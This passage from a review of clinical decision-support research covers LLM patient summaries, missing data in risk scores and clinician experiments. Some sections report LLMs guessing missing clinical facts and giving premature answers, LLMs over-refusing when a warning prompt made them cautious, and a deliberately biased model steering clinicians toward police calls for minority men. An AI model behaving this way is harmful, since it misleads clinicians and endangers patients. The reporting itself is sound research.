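| Fact list | 0.662 | 0.737 |
| Factual template | 0.649 | 0.763 |
| Record as plain text, no summary | 0.609 | 0.699 |

Removing the interpretation lowered the average AUC by 0.014 with 20 labelled cases, but by only 0.002 with all the labelled cases. Demirel and colleagues think this is because the LLM's medical knowledge partly makes up for a shortage of examples. A classifier trained on enough patients can learn from the data that a new diuretic and falling sodium are a bad combination.

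With 20 cases, the average doesn't show how much the effect of removing the interpretation varied between tasks. Removing it reduced the AUC for low platelets from 0.771 to 0.718, but raised it for pancreatic cancer from 0.843 to 0.878 and for low blood sugar from 0.670 to 0.709. A team with few labelled patients can't assume interpretation will help with its own task. Describing the results as based on 20 cases also makes all these methods look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers tuned each classifier on up to 100 further labelled cases.

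The fact list did worse than the stripped summary even with all the training data. Demirel and colleagues point out that the stripped summary kept its notes on missing information, which the fact list could omit. This is a good reason for a factual summary to note missing information. But the stripped summary may also have kept some interpretation. The LLM had chosen its facts while assessing the patient's risk, and the editing instructions required keeping section headings such as "Main risk factors" and "Protective factors", so a blood pressure reading could still be labelled as a risk factor.

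For a service with a thousand or more labelled patients, the factual template looks like the best choice. Its AUC was only 0.009 lower than the interpretive summary's, and its fixed fields are easier to audit. The team also had an LLM write a program to fill in the template, so no LLM had to read each new record, and the AUC was still 0.756. All these results come from coded data at a single institution, so they may not hold for free-text notes, where an LLM's reading matters more.

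### A summary that contains a risk score

Some pipelines also put a verdict in the summary. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) tested one on eight of the EHRSHOT tasks. An LLM read each patient's diagnoses and medicines and returned a risk category (low, moderate or high), a score between 0 and 1, the main factors for and against, and a short justification. It could also mark the evidence as insufficient. A smaller language model then made the prediction from this summary.

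The much simpler rival method counted how often each of 388 categories of diagnosis and medicine appeared in the past year and in the years before, and gave the counts to a conventional machine learning model. Many patients had several hospital visits, so the researchers ran the comparison twice, once with each patient's earliest labelled visit and once with the latest.

With the earliest visits, the count-based models had the better AUC on five tasks and the LLM pipeline on three. On a measure that focuses on finding rare cases, the count-based models did better on six tasks and the LLM pipeline on two. For the latest visits, the researchers left out readmission because it was too rare, leaving seven tasks. The count-based models had the best AUC on four of these and the LLM pipeline on two. On the rare-case measure, each did best on three. A third type of model did best on the remaining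 task on both measures.

With the earliest visits, the count-based models were clearly ahead for pancreatic cancer (0.917 against 0.861) and high blood pressure (0.729 against 0.682), but well behind for lupus (0.704 against 0.837). For transfers to intensive care, the two approaches were almost identical. With coded data, it again makes sense to start with a conventional model, though the lupus result suggests that an LLM may help with some diseases.

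One patient had a blocked bile duct, an infection of the bile ducts and abdominal pain. The LLM rated the risk of pancreatic cancer "moderate", with a score of 0.5. The smaller model leaned towards "yes", and the patient was diagnosed with the cancer. But only about 5% of patients in this task received that diagnosis, so a true probability of 0.5 would be about ten times the average, and few doctors would call that moderate. The classifier can learn from past patients what the LLM's 0.5 usually means, but a doctor reading the summary has no such help.

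### One summary for two kinds of reader

A phrase like "elevated prior risk" may help a classifier that has few examples to learn from. But the same phrase could lead Mrs K.'s doctor to decide on a diagnosis before looking at the evidence. Demirel and colleagues tested only classifiers, so their results don't support showing interpretive summaries to clinicians.

Giving the model the interpretive summary and the doctor the factual one would solve part of the problem. But if the doctor also sees the model's score, the LLM's interpretation still reaches her through a number whose origin she can't see. An auditor would need both texts to find out why a patient's score was high. With enough labelled patients, giving the model and the doctor the same factual template avoids this with little loss of accuracy.

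Removing the verdict from a summary also achieves little if a classifier adds one afterwards. The instructions for the high blood pressure template leave the conclusion to "downstream models or clinician judgment". In the experiment, the researchers placed each completed template inside a prompt that asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether the patient would develop the condition. The logistic regression then produced a probability from the numerical representation of the text, and the answer itself wasn't used. A clinic could show that probability to a doctor and let her decide. If it instead programs the software to label everyone above a cut-off "probable hypertension", the software makes the diagnosis, even if the summary contains none. Buyers should therefore check what the last stage of a pipeline outputs, as well as whether the summary is factual.

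### What clinicians want before a decision

Clinicians have often asked for help with the steps before the final decision. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with five physicians and a nurse about the Epic sepsis score. All six ignored the score. They complained that it was often wrong, that they couldn't tell why one patient scored higher than another, and that it gave them no idea what to do next. It also came too late. One emergency physician said that following it would put her department three to four hours behind its own diagnoses.

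The clinicians' deeper objection was that the score duplicated the final decision, the one step they felt they could do themselves. Zhang and colleagues divide diagnosis into four stages: forming hypotheses, gathering data, testing the hypotheses and deciding. The clinicians wanted help with the stages before the decision. One doubted that a score of 10% or 90% would change the decision, but would have welcomed a reminder to consider sepsis. Another wanted to know which tests to order and when.

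The researchers then built a prototype, SepsisLab, that estimates the risk of sepsis over the next four hours and shows how uncertain the estimate is. It also ranks five missing laboratory tests by how much each would reduce that uncertainty. Before ordering a test, a doctor can see how its result might change the forecast. Six clinicians who tried it liked it, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it would improve diagnosis.

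SepsisLab gives its advice at an earlier stage, but the advice is no less directive. "Order a lactate test" is a recommendation, even though it isn't a diagnosis. These clinicians therefore wanted something other than a list of facts, and a hospital can't assume that clinicians will prefer a more neutral summary.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, looked more closely at how particular pieces of information affect a doctor's thinking. They first accompanied six intensive care teams on their morning rounds. Then 25 physicians in specialist training thought aloud while planning treatment for four real sepsis patients, three with AI information and one without. The software found the 100 most similar past patients and used them to produce eight kinds of information:

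| Kind of information | What the physician saw |
|---|---|
| Typical features | How the patient resembled similar patients |
| Unusual features | How the patient differed from them |
| Risk score | How often similar patients died or needed a certain drug |
| Difference in risk between plans | Whether similar patients did better with one treatment |
| Common action | How often other clinicians chose a treatment |
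| Consensus action | Whether most clinicians chose the same treatment |
| Mention of a plan | A treatment named on the screen |
| Recommended plan | A treatment presented as the best |

Physicians were more likely to consider a treatment when the display named it. For one patient, every version of the AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw these displays, 12 considered diuretics, and nine of those chose to give them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. The groups were small, and the study didn't measure whether the decisions were good. The mention may well have been a useful reminder, but a designer who adds "consider a memory clinic" to Mrs K.'s summary as a harmless option should expect it to influence her doctor.

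Unusual features prompted some of the most careful reasoning, but Sivaraman and colleagues saw no effect from typical ones. Mrs K.'s doctor already knows that many 78-year-olds take blood-pressure tablets, so it would be more useful to point out a seven-week gap in collecting them by someone who had always collected them on time.

Physicians also wanted concrete statistics from identifiable groups of patients, which one called "true data". They valued help most where guidelines left room for judgement, such as in deciding how much fluid to give, and least where they already followed a protocol. Some wanted to form their own impression first. One physician said they would return to an unusual heart rate only if the first treatment wasn't working. A clinic could follow this preference by showing the facts in each domain first and keeping the domain scores behind a button until the doctor has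 read those facts.

These preferences point towards a factual summary that highlights what is unusual or missing. "No cognitive test on file" is a fact that gives Mrs K.'s doctor an obvious next step without recommending it. It may influence the doctor nearly as much as a recommendation would, but the doctor can see exactly what it is based on.

### Omitted, invented, outdated and slanted findings

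A summary with no interpretive words can still mislead by leaving things out. Omissions are the hardest errors for a reader to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. Demirel and colleagues' interpretive summaries averaged 853 tokens, compared with 5,980 for the records in plain text, so they had to leave out most of each record. The team had already cut off the longest records at about 8,200 tokens. Because these records listed the newest visits first, the cut probably removed the oldest visits for some patients.

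Fixed templates omit any information they have no field for. In the invented case of falling sodium, the interpretive and stripped summaries both include the woman's mild heart failure, which can also lower sodium, but the completed template omits it because its designers' LLM had not created a field for it. The template also omits her tiredness and nausea. An "anything else relevant" field would help, but it would make the summaries somewhat less uniform.

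To find omissions in a summary, reviewers have to start from the record. A doctor could read a sample of full records, list the facts that matter in each domain, and then check which of those facts are missing from the summaries. Reviewers who read the summary first are likely to check only whether the record supports what it contains.

Invented findings are easier to catch if every entry quotes a source passage. Ordinary software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the record, but a person still has to judge whether they support the finding. For example, "Daughter says she repeats questions" may be quoted accurately but doesn't support "progressive memory loss". An invented negative finding, such as "no language problems" for Mrs K., has no passage to check, which is one reason undocumented facts need separate treatment.

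Old diagnoses can mislead because a summary may quote them accurately from the record after the problem has resolved. One of the sepsis patients in Sivaraman and colleagues' study had a history of heart valve disease, which the software highlighted as unusual. This could have been a reason to give less fluid, but her latest heart scan showed no current valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the highlighted history spent extra time on the contradiction, decided that the problem had resolved, and felt able to give more fluid. Without the scan result, the old diagnosis might have led them to give less. Each diagnosis in a summary should therefore include the dates it was first recorded and last confirmed. For Mrs K., this would distinguish "confusion, 2019, during an infection" from a current problem.

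Selective emphasis can distort a summary even when every statement in it is true and current. Gao and colleagues compared how much of each summary and how much of the original record concerned different areas of medicine. When the task was to predict pancreatic cancer, the LLM gave more space to hormonal and metabolic conditions and less to the nervous system. It did the opposite when the task was to predict transfer to intensive care.

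Some selection is useful, since a doctor worried about pancreatic cancer wants to know about new diabetes. But the question can also bias which facts the summary includes. An LLM asked to summarise Mrs K.'s risk of dementia may keep every forgotten appointment and drop the hearing problem that explains why she asks people to repeat themselves. The clinics can test for this by summarising the same records twice, once for dementia and once for a general check-up, and having a doctor review the facts that appear in only one version.

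## Handling facts missing from the record

If Mrs K.'s record says nothing about language and the software fills in "no problem", that finding is invented. Most clinical scores add points for abnormal findings, so counting an unknown fact as normal can make the total too low but not too high. A patient with an incomplete record can then be placed in a lower risk category than an equally ill patient whose doctor wrote everything down.

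It is sometimes reasonable to assume that a finding missing from the record was normal, because doctors often leave out normal findings. If the notes on a sprained wrist don't mention coughing up blood, the patient almost certainly hasn't coughed up blood. The assumption is much weaker for anything that someone has to measure, because a blood test that nobody ran has no result.

### The HEART score without a troponin result

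Emergency doctors use the HEART score to estimate the risk of a serious cardiac event in patients with chest pain. It gives 0 to 2 points each for the patient's history, heart tracing (ECG), age, risk factors and level of troponin, a protein that heart muscle releases into the blood when damaged. A total of 0–3 is low risk, 4–6 is moderate and 7 or more is high.

Suppose the doctor has scored the first four items but the troponin result isn't back:

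| Points so far | Possible totals | Possible categories | Could troponin change the category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3 | Low | No |
| 3 | 3–5 | Low or moderate | Yes |
| 4 | 4–6 | Moderate | No |
| 5 | 5–7 | Moderate or high | Yes |

Software that treats the missing troponin result as normal would classify the patient with 3 points as low risk. If the actual result adds even one point, that patient belongs in the moderate group. The same assumption doesn't change the category of the patient with 4 points.

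Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) express this as a rule in *ClinDet-Bench*. If *S*min and *S*max are the lowest and highest totals still possible and *T* is the threshold, the known facts determine whether the total reaches *T* when *S*min ≥ *T* or *S*max < *T*. With two thresholds, as in HEART, the rule has to hold for both.

The rule determines only the score's category. A doctor would still want the troponin result for the patient with 4 points, because it helps show whether the patient is having a heart attack.

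### LLMs that answer too early or not at all

An LLM could in principle work out the possible totals. Watanabe and colleagues tested eight LLMs on 94 short cases based on 16 clinical scores, testing each LLM only on the scores it had already explained correctly. When the cases were complete, the LLMs were right at least 93% of the time.

The eight LLMs did much worse when missing facts left the category open and the correct response was "unable to determine". When asked only for a final answer, GPT-5.2 gave that response in 11% of these cases, and Llama 4 Maverick, the best of the eight, did so in 64%. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.2's figure to 57%. The LLMs gave 125 wrong answers after reasoning step by step, 102 of them because they assumed a plausible value for a missing fact.

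The LLMs also made the opposite mistake and declined to answer when the known facts were enough. When the researchers added a strong warning against mistakes to the step-by-step prompt, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose from 73% to 86% on the open cases but fell from 81% to 62% on the settled ones. The warning made the LLM more cautious in general, but no better at distinguishing the two kinds of case. Asking the LLMs to check their own answers didn't solve the problem either.

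### Letting the LLM read and code decide

Vera Zúñiga, whose design came up earlier, gives the LLM only the reading. The system works in four steps:

1. The LLM marks each input as present, absent or unknown, and copies the words in the note that support any claim of "present" or "absent".
2. Code checks that those exact words appear in the note. If they don't, the input becomes unknown.
3. Code converts the units and works out every category that the unknown inputs still allow.
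4. If only one category is possible, the system reports it. Otherwise it asks the clinician for a fact that could change the category, and recalculates after each answer.

Suppose a patient has 1 HEART point so far, with both the ECG and the troponin unknown. The total could be anything from 1 to 5, so the system might ask about the ECG first. If the ECG is normal, the range shrinks to 1–3, the patient is low risk, and the system has no reason to ask about troponin. If the ECG scores one point, the range is 2–4 and the troponin result could change the risk category.

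To test the method, Vera Zúñiga created 1,200 artificial emergency cases, 200 for each of six calculators. Each input had a 30% chance of being left out of the note, and half the cases were chosen so that the note didn't contain enough information to determine the category. One LLM wrote the notes, a smaller one extracted the facts, and a program that knew the hidden answers played the clinician. The comparison included Claude Opus 5.5 as an LLM agent that read the notes, asked its own questions and could run the calculator.

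| Method | Correct category | Questions per patient | Patients placed too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for every missing fact | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.1% |
| Ask only for facts that could change the category | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.1% |
| LLM agent | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.1% |
| Treat missing facts as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 8.5% |

Asking selectively halved the number of questions without reducing accuracy. Treating missing facts as normal put about one patient in twelve into too low a risk category.

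Vera Zúñiga then made the simulated clinician less reliable, so that it couldn't answer 10% of questions and got another 5% wrong. Treating missing facts as normal now had slightly higher overall accuracy than asking selectively, at 88.0% against 87.0%. But this measure counted a refusal to answer as an error, which favoured the method that seldom asks and so seldom gets "I don't know" in reply. A hospital that compared only overall accuracy would pick this method even though it is more dangerous. When it did give a category, it was right only 89–91% of the time, compared with about 97% for the selective method, and it still placed 8.4% of patients in too low a category.

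The agent's accuracy fell to 83.5%, and it answered too early in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.2% with the reliable clinician. That is far better than the LLMs in Watanabe and colleagues' test, though the agent was a newer model with a calculator and a chance to ask questions. On deliberately messy notes, the agent was also more accurate than the selective method (99.8% versus 98.6%). The case for using code is therefore that it can't give a category before the extracted facts settle it and that an auditor can rerun the calculation and get the same result, rather than that it is more accurate than a strong LLM.

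The LLM extractor still marked an undocumented fact as "absent" about once in every 45 cases. A much smaller LLM, running on a laptop, marked 17% of the negative findings in the notes as unknown, which led to extra questions instead of false reassurance.

The exact percentages will not carry over to a real hospital, because the notes were artificial and tidy. Treating missing facts as normal also becomes less accurate as more facts are missing. In a further simulation with perfect extraction, the method's accuracy fell from 96.4% when a tenth of the facts were missing to 82.4% when half were.

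### A benchmark that fills in the blanks

Vera Zúñiga mainly criticizes a convention in *MedCalc-Bench*, a widely used test of whether LLMs can calculate medical scores from patient notes. Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) required every note to contain the numerical values for its score but let it omit up to half of the inputs. When extracting the facts, they marked omitted ones "Not Mentioned". Their scoring code then treated any unmentioned yes/no item as absent, which erased the distinction between the two that their data had recorded.

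A missing fact matters when it could change the patient's risk category. For example, a 70-year-old man has pneumonia, and his note doesn't record whether he is confused, which is worth one point on the CURB-65 severity score. His age, low blood pressure and high blood urea already give him 3 points, enough for the highest category, so confusion wouldn't change his category. If his blood pressure were normal, he would have 2 points, and confusion would move him from the middle category to the highest.

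The convention gives each benchmark question the single correct answer it needs, but it also rewards an LLM for guessing where a careful doctor would ask. By contrast, a prompt in *CMQCIC-Bench* (2025), a Chinese benchmark on hospital quality indicators, tells the LLM to treat any fact that isn't in the record as "Not Sure" and allows "Not Sure" as a final answer.

Vera Zúñiga's real case reports come from MedCalc-Bench. The share with enough information to settle the category was 13% for HEART and 90% for PERC, a checklist for ruling out a blood clot in the lung. A single abnormal item settles the PERC result.

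Treating missing facts as normal gave the right category in 69% of the reports overall and 22% of those for HEART. Both figures are less reliable than they look because "right" means matching the benchmark's labels, which themselves treat unmentioned yes/no items as absent. For HEART, the facts the LLM extracted also matched the benchmark's facts only 73% of the time, so some of the category mismatches come from different readings of the notes.

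Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* that at least 27% of the test labels are wrong or impossible to calculate. Three physicians reworked 50 of the most disputed cases and agreed with the original label in only ten. The audit flagged one question that required a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low. Ye and colleagues want benchmarks to accept "N/A" as a correct answer when a score can't be calculated.

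Errors in a benchmark's labels can also spread, since developers use such labels to train LLMs. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small LLM on the original labels and another on their corrected labels. On the 50 physician-checked cases, the copy trained on corrected labels scored 52% and the other scored 38%.

A separate audit supports leaving the arithmetic to code. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) gave LLMs the calculator's specification along with the question, and accuracy rose from about 52% to 81–85%. Much of the apparent weakness in clinical reasoning was therefore a failure to recall formulas.

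### Impute, show a range, ask or withhold

A pipeline that keeps "unknown" separate from "absent" still has to do something with the unknowns.

| Choice | Suitable when | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Impute (estimate the missing value) | Nobody can supply the fact in time, and other data predict it well | The estimate is wrong for this patient, and the final score looks as certain as any other |
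| Show a range | A clinician has time to interpret it | The range is too wide to help, or the reader just takes the middle |
| Ask for the fact | Someone can answer, and the answer could change the decision | Staff don't know, answer wrongly or tire of the questions |
| Withhold the score | The decision is risky and the known facts leave it open | Care is delayed, or the patient drops out of sight |

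Kappen and colleagues' model predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery at a hospital in Utrecht. They had to impute missing values because the software calculated the risk while the patient was under anaesthetic, when the doctor could no longer ask the patient anything. A later section covers the model's effect on care.

According to *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings*, four of the model's seven predictors were always available when an operation began: age, sex, whether the anaesthetic was inhaled, and whether the patient was going home the same day. The other three, which could be missing, were smoking, a history of motion sickness or of nausea after surgery, and whether the operation was a high-risk type, mainly abdominal or middle-ear surgery. The type of operation was often missing because staff recorded it only as free text, so the team estimated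 it from the surgical department.

Under the model's published weights, a 50-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, has no history of nausea, is staying overnight and receives an inhaled anaesthetic has a risk of 50% if her operation is not a high-risk type and 61% if it is. If the type is not recorded, her estimated risk depends on how the gap is filled. For example, if 80% of her department's operations are high-risk, compared with 40% across the hospital (both figures are invented), weighting the two risks by the department's figure gives 59%, while using the hospital-wide figure gives 54%. Assuming the operation is not high-risk gives 50%. Kappen and colleagues recommend the first kind of estimate over using an overall average or dropping the predictor.

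Estimating a missing value from a patient's other data can mislead if the reason the value is missing is related to the value itself, a weakness listed in *Missing data and prediction*. For instance, doctors may not test the memory of patients who seem sharp, and patients with failing memories may forget to come for the test. A model trained on patients who took the test would give poor estimates for both groups.

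Imputation can also be hard to run in a clinic. *Real-time handling of Missing Predictor Values* (Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues, 2020) points out that many methods need immediate access to other patients' data. *Dynamic survival prediction of end-stage kidney disease using random survival forests* uses a simpler method, reusing the patient's last result, because clinicians often do the same. That works for measurements that change slowly, but an old result could hide a sudden decline. With any method, the screen should mark the filled-in value as an estimate, in line with the FDA's advice on missing data.

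Software can produce a range by imputing missing values several times. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, on patients in hospital with COVID-19, describes drawing five plausible values for each missing one and reporting the average and spread of the resulting risks. This range covers likely values, whereas the HEART ranges above cover every possible value. The difference matters when an unlikely value would be dangerous. Troponin was normal in 75% of Vera Zúñiga's simulated patients, so assuming a normal result for patients with 3 HEART points would put about one in four in too low a category. Checking the blood result takes little effort and avoids this error.

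Withholding a score until the patient's category is settled does more harm in screening. Suppose that Mrs K.'s 22% risk would become 60% if a cognitive test were abnormal and 8% if it were normal. The clinics' cut-off for offering a test is 10%, so the missing result could put her on either side of it. If the clinics insisted on a settled category, they would withhold her score because she hasn't had the test that the score is meant to help them offer. They also can't question 10,000 people before deciding whom to invite. The average of 22% is the right figure for that decision, provided it is calibrated for patients with no test on file. When Mrs K. comes in, her doctor can fill the gaps by asking about her language and testing her memory.

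For a lumbar puncture, it makes more sense to withhold the score until someone has tested her memory, because the procedure is riskier and can wait. The clinics would also need to decide where to list patients without a score. Putting them at the bottom of a worklist sorted by risk would treat "unknown" as "low risk", and the patients hidden this way will often be those who see a doctor least. A separate list for these patients, with a named person responsible for it, would keep them visible.

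## Score, flag or recommendation: experiments with clinicians

Mrs K.'s risk score may be wrong even when nothing is missing from her record, so her doctor has to be able to disagree with it. Supporters of less directive output expect doctors to disagree more readily with "22%" than with "Arrange a cognitive assessment". Researchers can test this by giving clinicians vignettes (written descriptions of patients) with advice that is sometimes wrong, and randomly varying the form the advice takes. A good display should help clinicians reject wrong advice and use right advice. Making every message weaker would make them less likely to follow either.

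### Flags and recommendations about calling the police

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise to respond to eight calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and the researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion, so the same story could be about a white man for one participant and an African-American man for another.

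One group had no advice. The others had advice from a language model, either an unbiased one or one the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. This training took only 2,000 short example sentences. Some of those given advice saw a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others saw a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

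The table gives the clinicians' results as odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. With an odds ratio of 1.54, a 30% chance of calling the police would rise to about 40%.

| Effect on clinicians' odds of calling the police | Recommendations | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model: man is African-American, not white | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
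| Biased model: man is Muslim, not of unstated religion | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| Biased model: advice points to the police | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |
| Unbiased model: advice points to the police | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |

Clinicians who saw no advice showed no significant bias. Those who saw the biased model's recommendations were more likely to call the police for African-American and Muslim men, but those who saw its flags were not. Clinical training gave little protection against biased recommendations, since the odds ratios for non-experts who saw them were similar (1.55 and 1.72).

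This is the best experimental evidence for less directive output, but flags also weakened the effect of the unbiased model, reducing the odds ratio from 2.74 to 1.57. If clinicians call the police in 30% of cases without a prompt, an odds ratio of 2.74 would raise that to 54%, and 1.57 would raise it to 40%. The experiment didn't measure whether calling the police was the right decision, so it can't show whether ignoring the unbiased model did any harm.

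The evidence on race is also weaker than it looks. With flags, the confidence interval for African-American men extends to 1.65, so it includes the 1.54 found with recommendations. The results for Muslim men differ more clearly between flags and recommendations.

The two displays also differed in how often they showed a message, not only in wording. Participants in the recommendation group saw advice on every call, to send either the police or medical help. Those in the flag group saw no message when the equivalent advice would have been to send medical help. This may explain part of the difference between the groups.

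Adam and colleagues liken flags to risk scores because neither recommends an action. But a flag is binary, so a doctor who sees one beside Mrs K.'s name doesn't know whether her risk is 11% or 90%. The experiment supports replacing a recommendation ("call the police") with a flag ("risk of violence"), but it did not test replacing either with a number.

### One recommendation or several options in sepsis

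An experiment with intensive care doctors suggests the opposite. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) recruited 228 American critical care physicians for a preregistered study (one whose analysis plan is published in advance). Each physician chose treatments for four to six real sepsis patients, with 14 to 16 options for each patient. Five sepsis experts had rated every option beforehand, and the researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the top rating for that patient.

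The researchers deliberately chose complex cases. In an earlier test on the records of 6,928 patients, the software's recommendations had looked better overall than the treatments doctors gave. That advantage shrank or disappeared in several kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

Physicians saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice. The last column gives the estimated share of choices that would have been optimal if physicians had always followed the advice.

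| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

After correcting for the number of comparisons, only the recommendation and the options to avoid differed significantly (p = 0.002). The recommendation's lead over the options to consider could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). No group did significantly better or worse than physicians without advice, although the difference for the recommendation group was fairly close to significant (p = 0.077).

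The experiment therefore doesn't show that a single recommendation improves care, but it is evidence against the assumption, similar to the FDA's in 2022, that giving doctors more options protects them from bad advice. Physicians who always followed the advice, whether it was a single recommendation or options to consider, would have made an optimal choice less than a third of the time. Those given the single recommendation did at least as well as those given options.

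All three displays named treatments, including "options to avoid", which named treatments physicians should not use. None showed a risk score alone, so the results can't show whether physicians would have made better or worse choices if they had seen only "30% risk of death".

### How physicians adapted poor advice

The physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself, partly because many changed it instead of accepting or rejecting it. The software chose from a grid with four options for managing fluid and three for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. If it recommended more than a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, a physician might give the fluid and add a vasopressor. Sivaraman and colleagues call a plan like this "adjacent" because it is one step from the recommendation on the grid.

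When the recommendation was poor, 39% of physicians' choices were adjacent to it, compared with 26% when they decided without advice. Adjacent choices fell from 49% to 21% when the recommendation was good. The rise with poor advice was not significant on its own (p = 0.09), but it differed significantly from the fall with good advice. Physicians seem to have noticed, at least some of the time, that a poor plan needed changing.

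Some physicians also overrelied on the recommendation. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

The other displays led to less adaptation. Physicians who saw options to consider picked one of them more often, whether or not the options were good. Those who saw options to avoid tended to avoid the listed treatments even when one of them was a good choice. Participants' comments suggest that a longer list took attention away from the patient. One wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the case. Five of those seven had seen a single recommendation, but that is too few people to explain the result.

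Adapting poor advice helped because plans adjacent to a poor recommendation were optimal far more often than plans further away. If the best treatment had been on the other side of the grid, moving one step from the software's suggestion would still have left patients with a poor plan.

A yes/no decision also gives a doctor less to adapt. If the software recommends referring Mrs K. to a memory clinic, her doctor could offer a short memory test first, which is a kind of adjacent plan. But if the output is "dementia: yes", the only alternative is "no". The sepsis results apply better to treatment plans with several parts than to diagnoses.

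### Tests of bare probabilities

Designers of score-only systems most need an experiment that randomly shows clinicians a probability, a flag or a recommendation from the same model, with the same errors. Neither Adam and colleagues nor Sivaraman and colleagues ran one. In 2018 Kappen and colleagues found hardly any direct evidence comparing assistive and directive output, so their own studies in real surgery, covered in the next section, are especially important.

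Experiments with probabilities usually compare ways of presenting them. Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015), in *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, randomised British doctors to four presentations of the same diagnostic information about an invented disease: a written summary, two kinds of chart and a tree of patient numbers. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, clinicians judged the prognosis of three invented patients with advanced lung cancer, first without and then with a computer's estimate, which was absolute, relative to a reference, or both. Neither experiment gave any group a recommended action, so neither can show whether probabilities or recommendations cause more overreliance.

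A prognosis can strongly influence clinicians even when it comes without a recommended action. In Bruun, White and colleagues' *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, clinicians judged how likely patients with advanced cancer were to die soon. They gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than another clinician.

The size of the score probably matters too. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found only two on showing clinicians how certain the software was. In one of them, showing the certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the software was highly certain, possibly because they stopped questioning it. With a score of 22%, Mrs K.'s doctor still has to work out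 the diagnosis, but a doctor might treat a score of 97% as a diagnosis in itself. If so, a score-only design protects least against overreliance when an overconfident model is most wrong, which is another reason to check calibration for high scores.

### Wrong predictions with explanations

Designers often expect an explanation to help clinicians notice errors, and the FDA's review criterion is based partly on the same hope. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They showed clinicians nine vignettes of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the software's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

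*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Explaining the biased model's predictions did not reduce the harm. The software predicted diagnoses but did not recommend treatments, so withholding a recommendation was not enough to prevent overreliance. But a predicted diagnosis is close to a yes/no answer, so the result may not apply to a summary or a moderate probability.

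*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes another experiment, in which dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3% when the software was right and fell by 7% when it was wrong. At those rates, the software has to be right more than 70% of the time to improve accuracy on average.

Explanations had mixed effects on clinicians' performance. Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured these effects, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse. Some explanations made no medical sense, which exposed a bad prediction and appropriately lowered clinicians' trust. In three studies, though, explanations made clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice.

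An explanation may also add little to a prediction that clinicians already accept. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the software's predictions. It reached 88.5% when the software also highlighted the relevant parts of the image, but this further gain was not significant.

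In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) found much the same with drug doses. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and vasopressors for sepsis patients. The software's suggested dose shifted their fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour. Adding a list of the factors behind the suggestion did not increase the shift, which averaged 85 ml an hour.

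The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were didn't match how much the explanations changed their prescriptions. A hospital that chooses a display because its doctors say it helps them think may therefore choose one that doesn't affect their decisions. To find out, it has to compare their decisions with and without the display.

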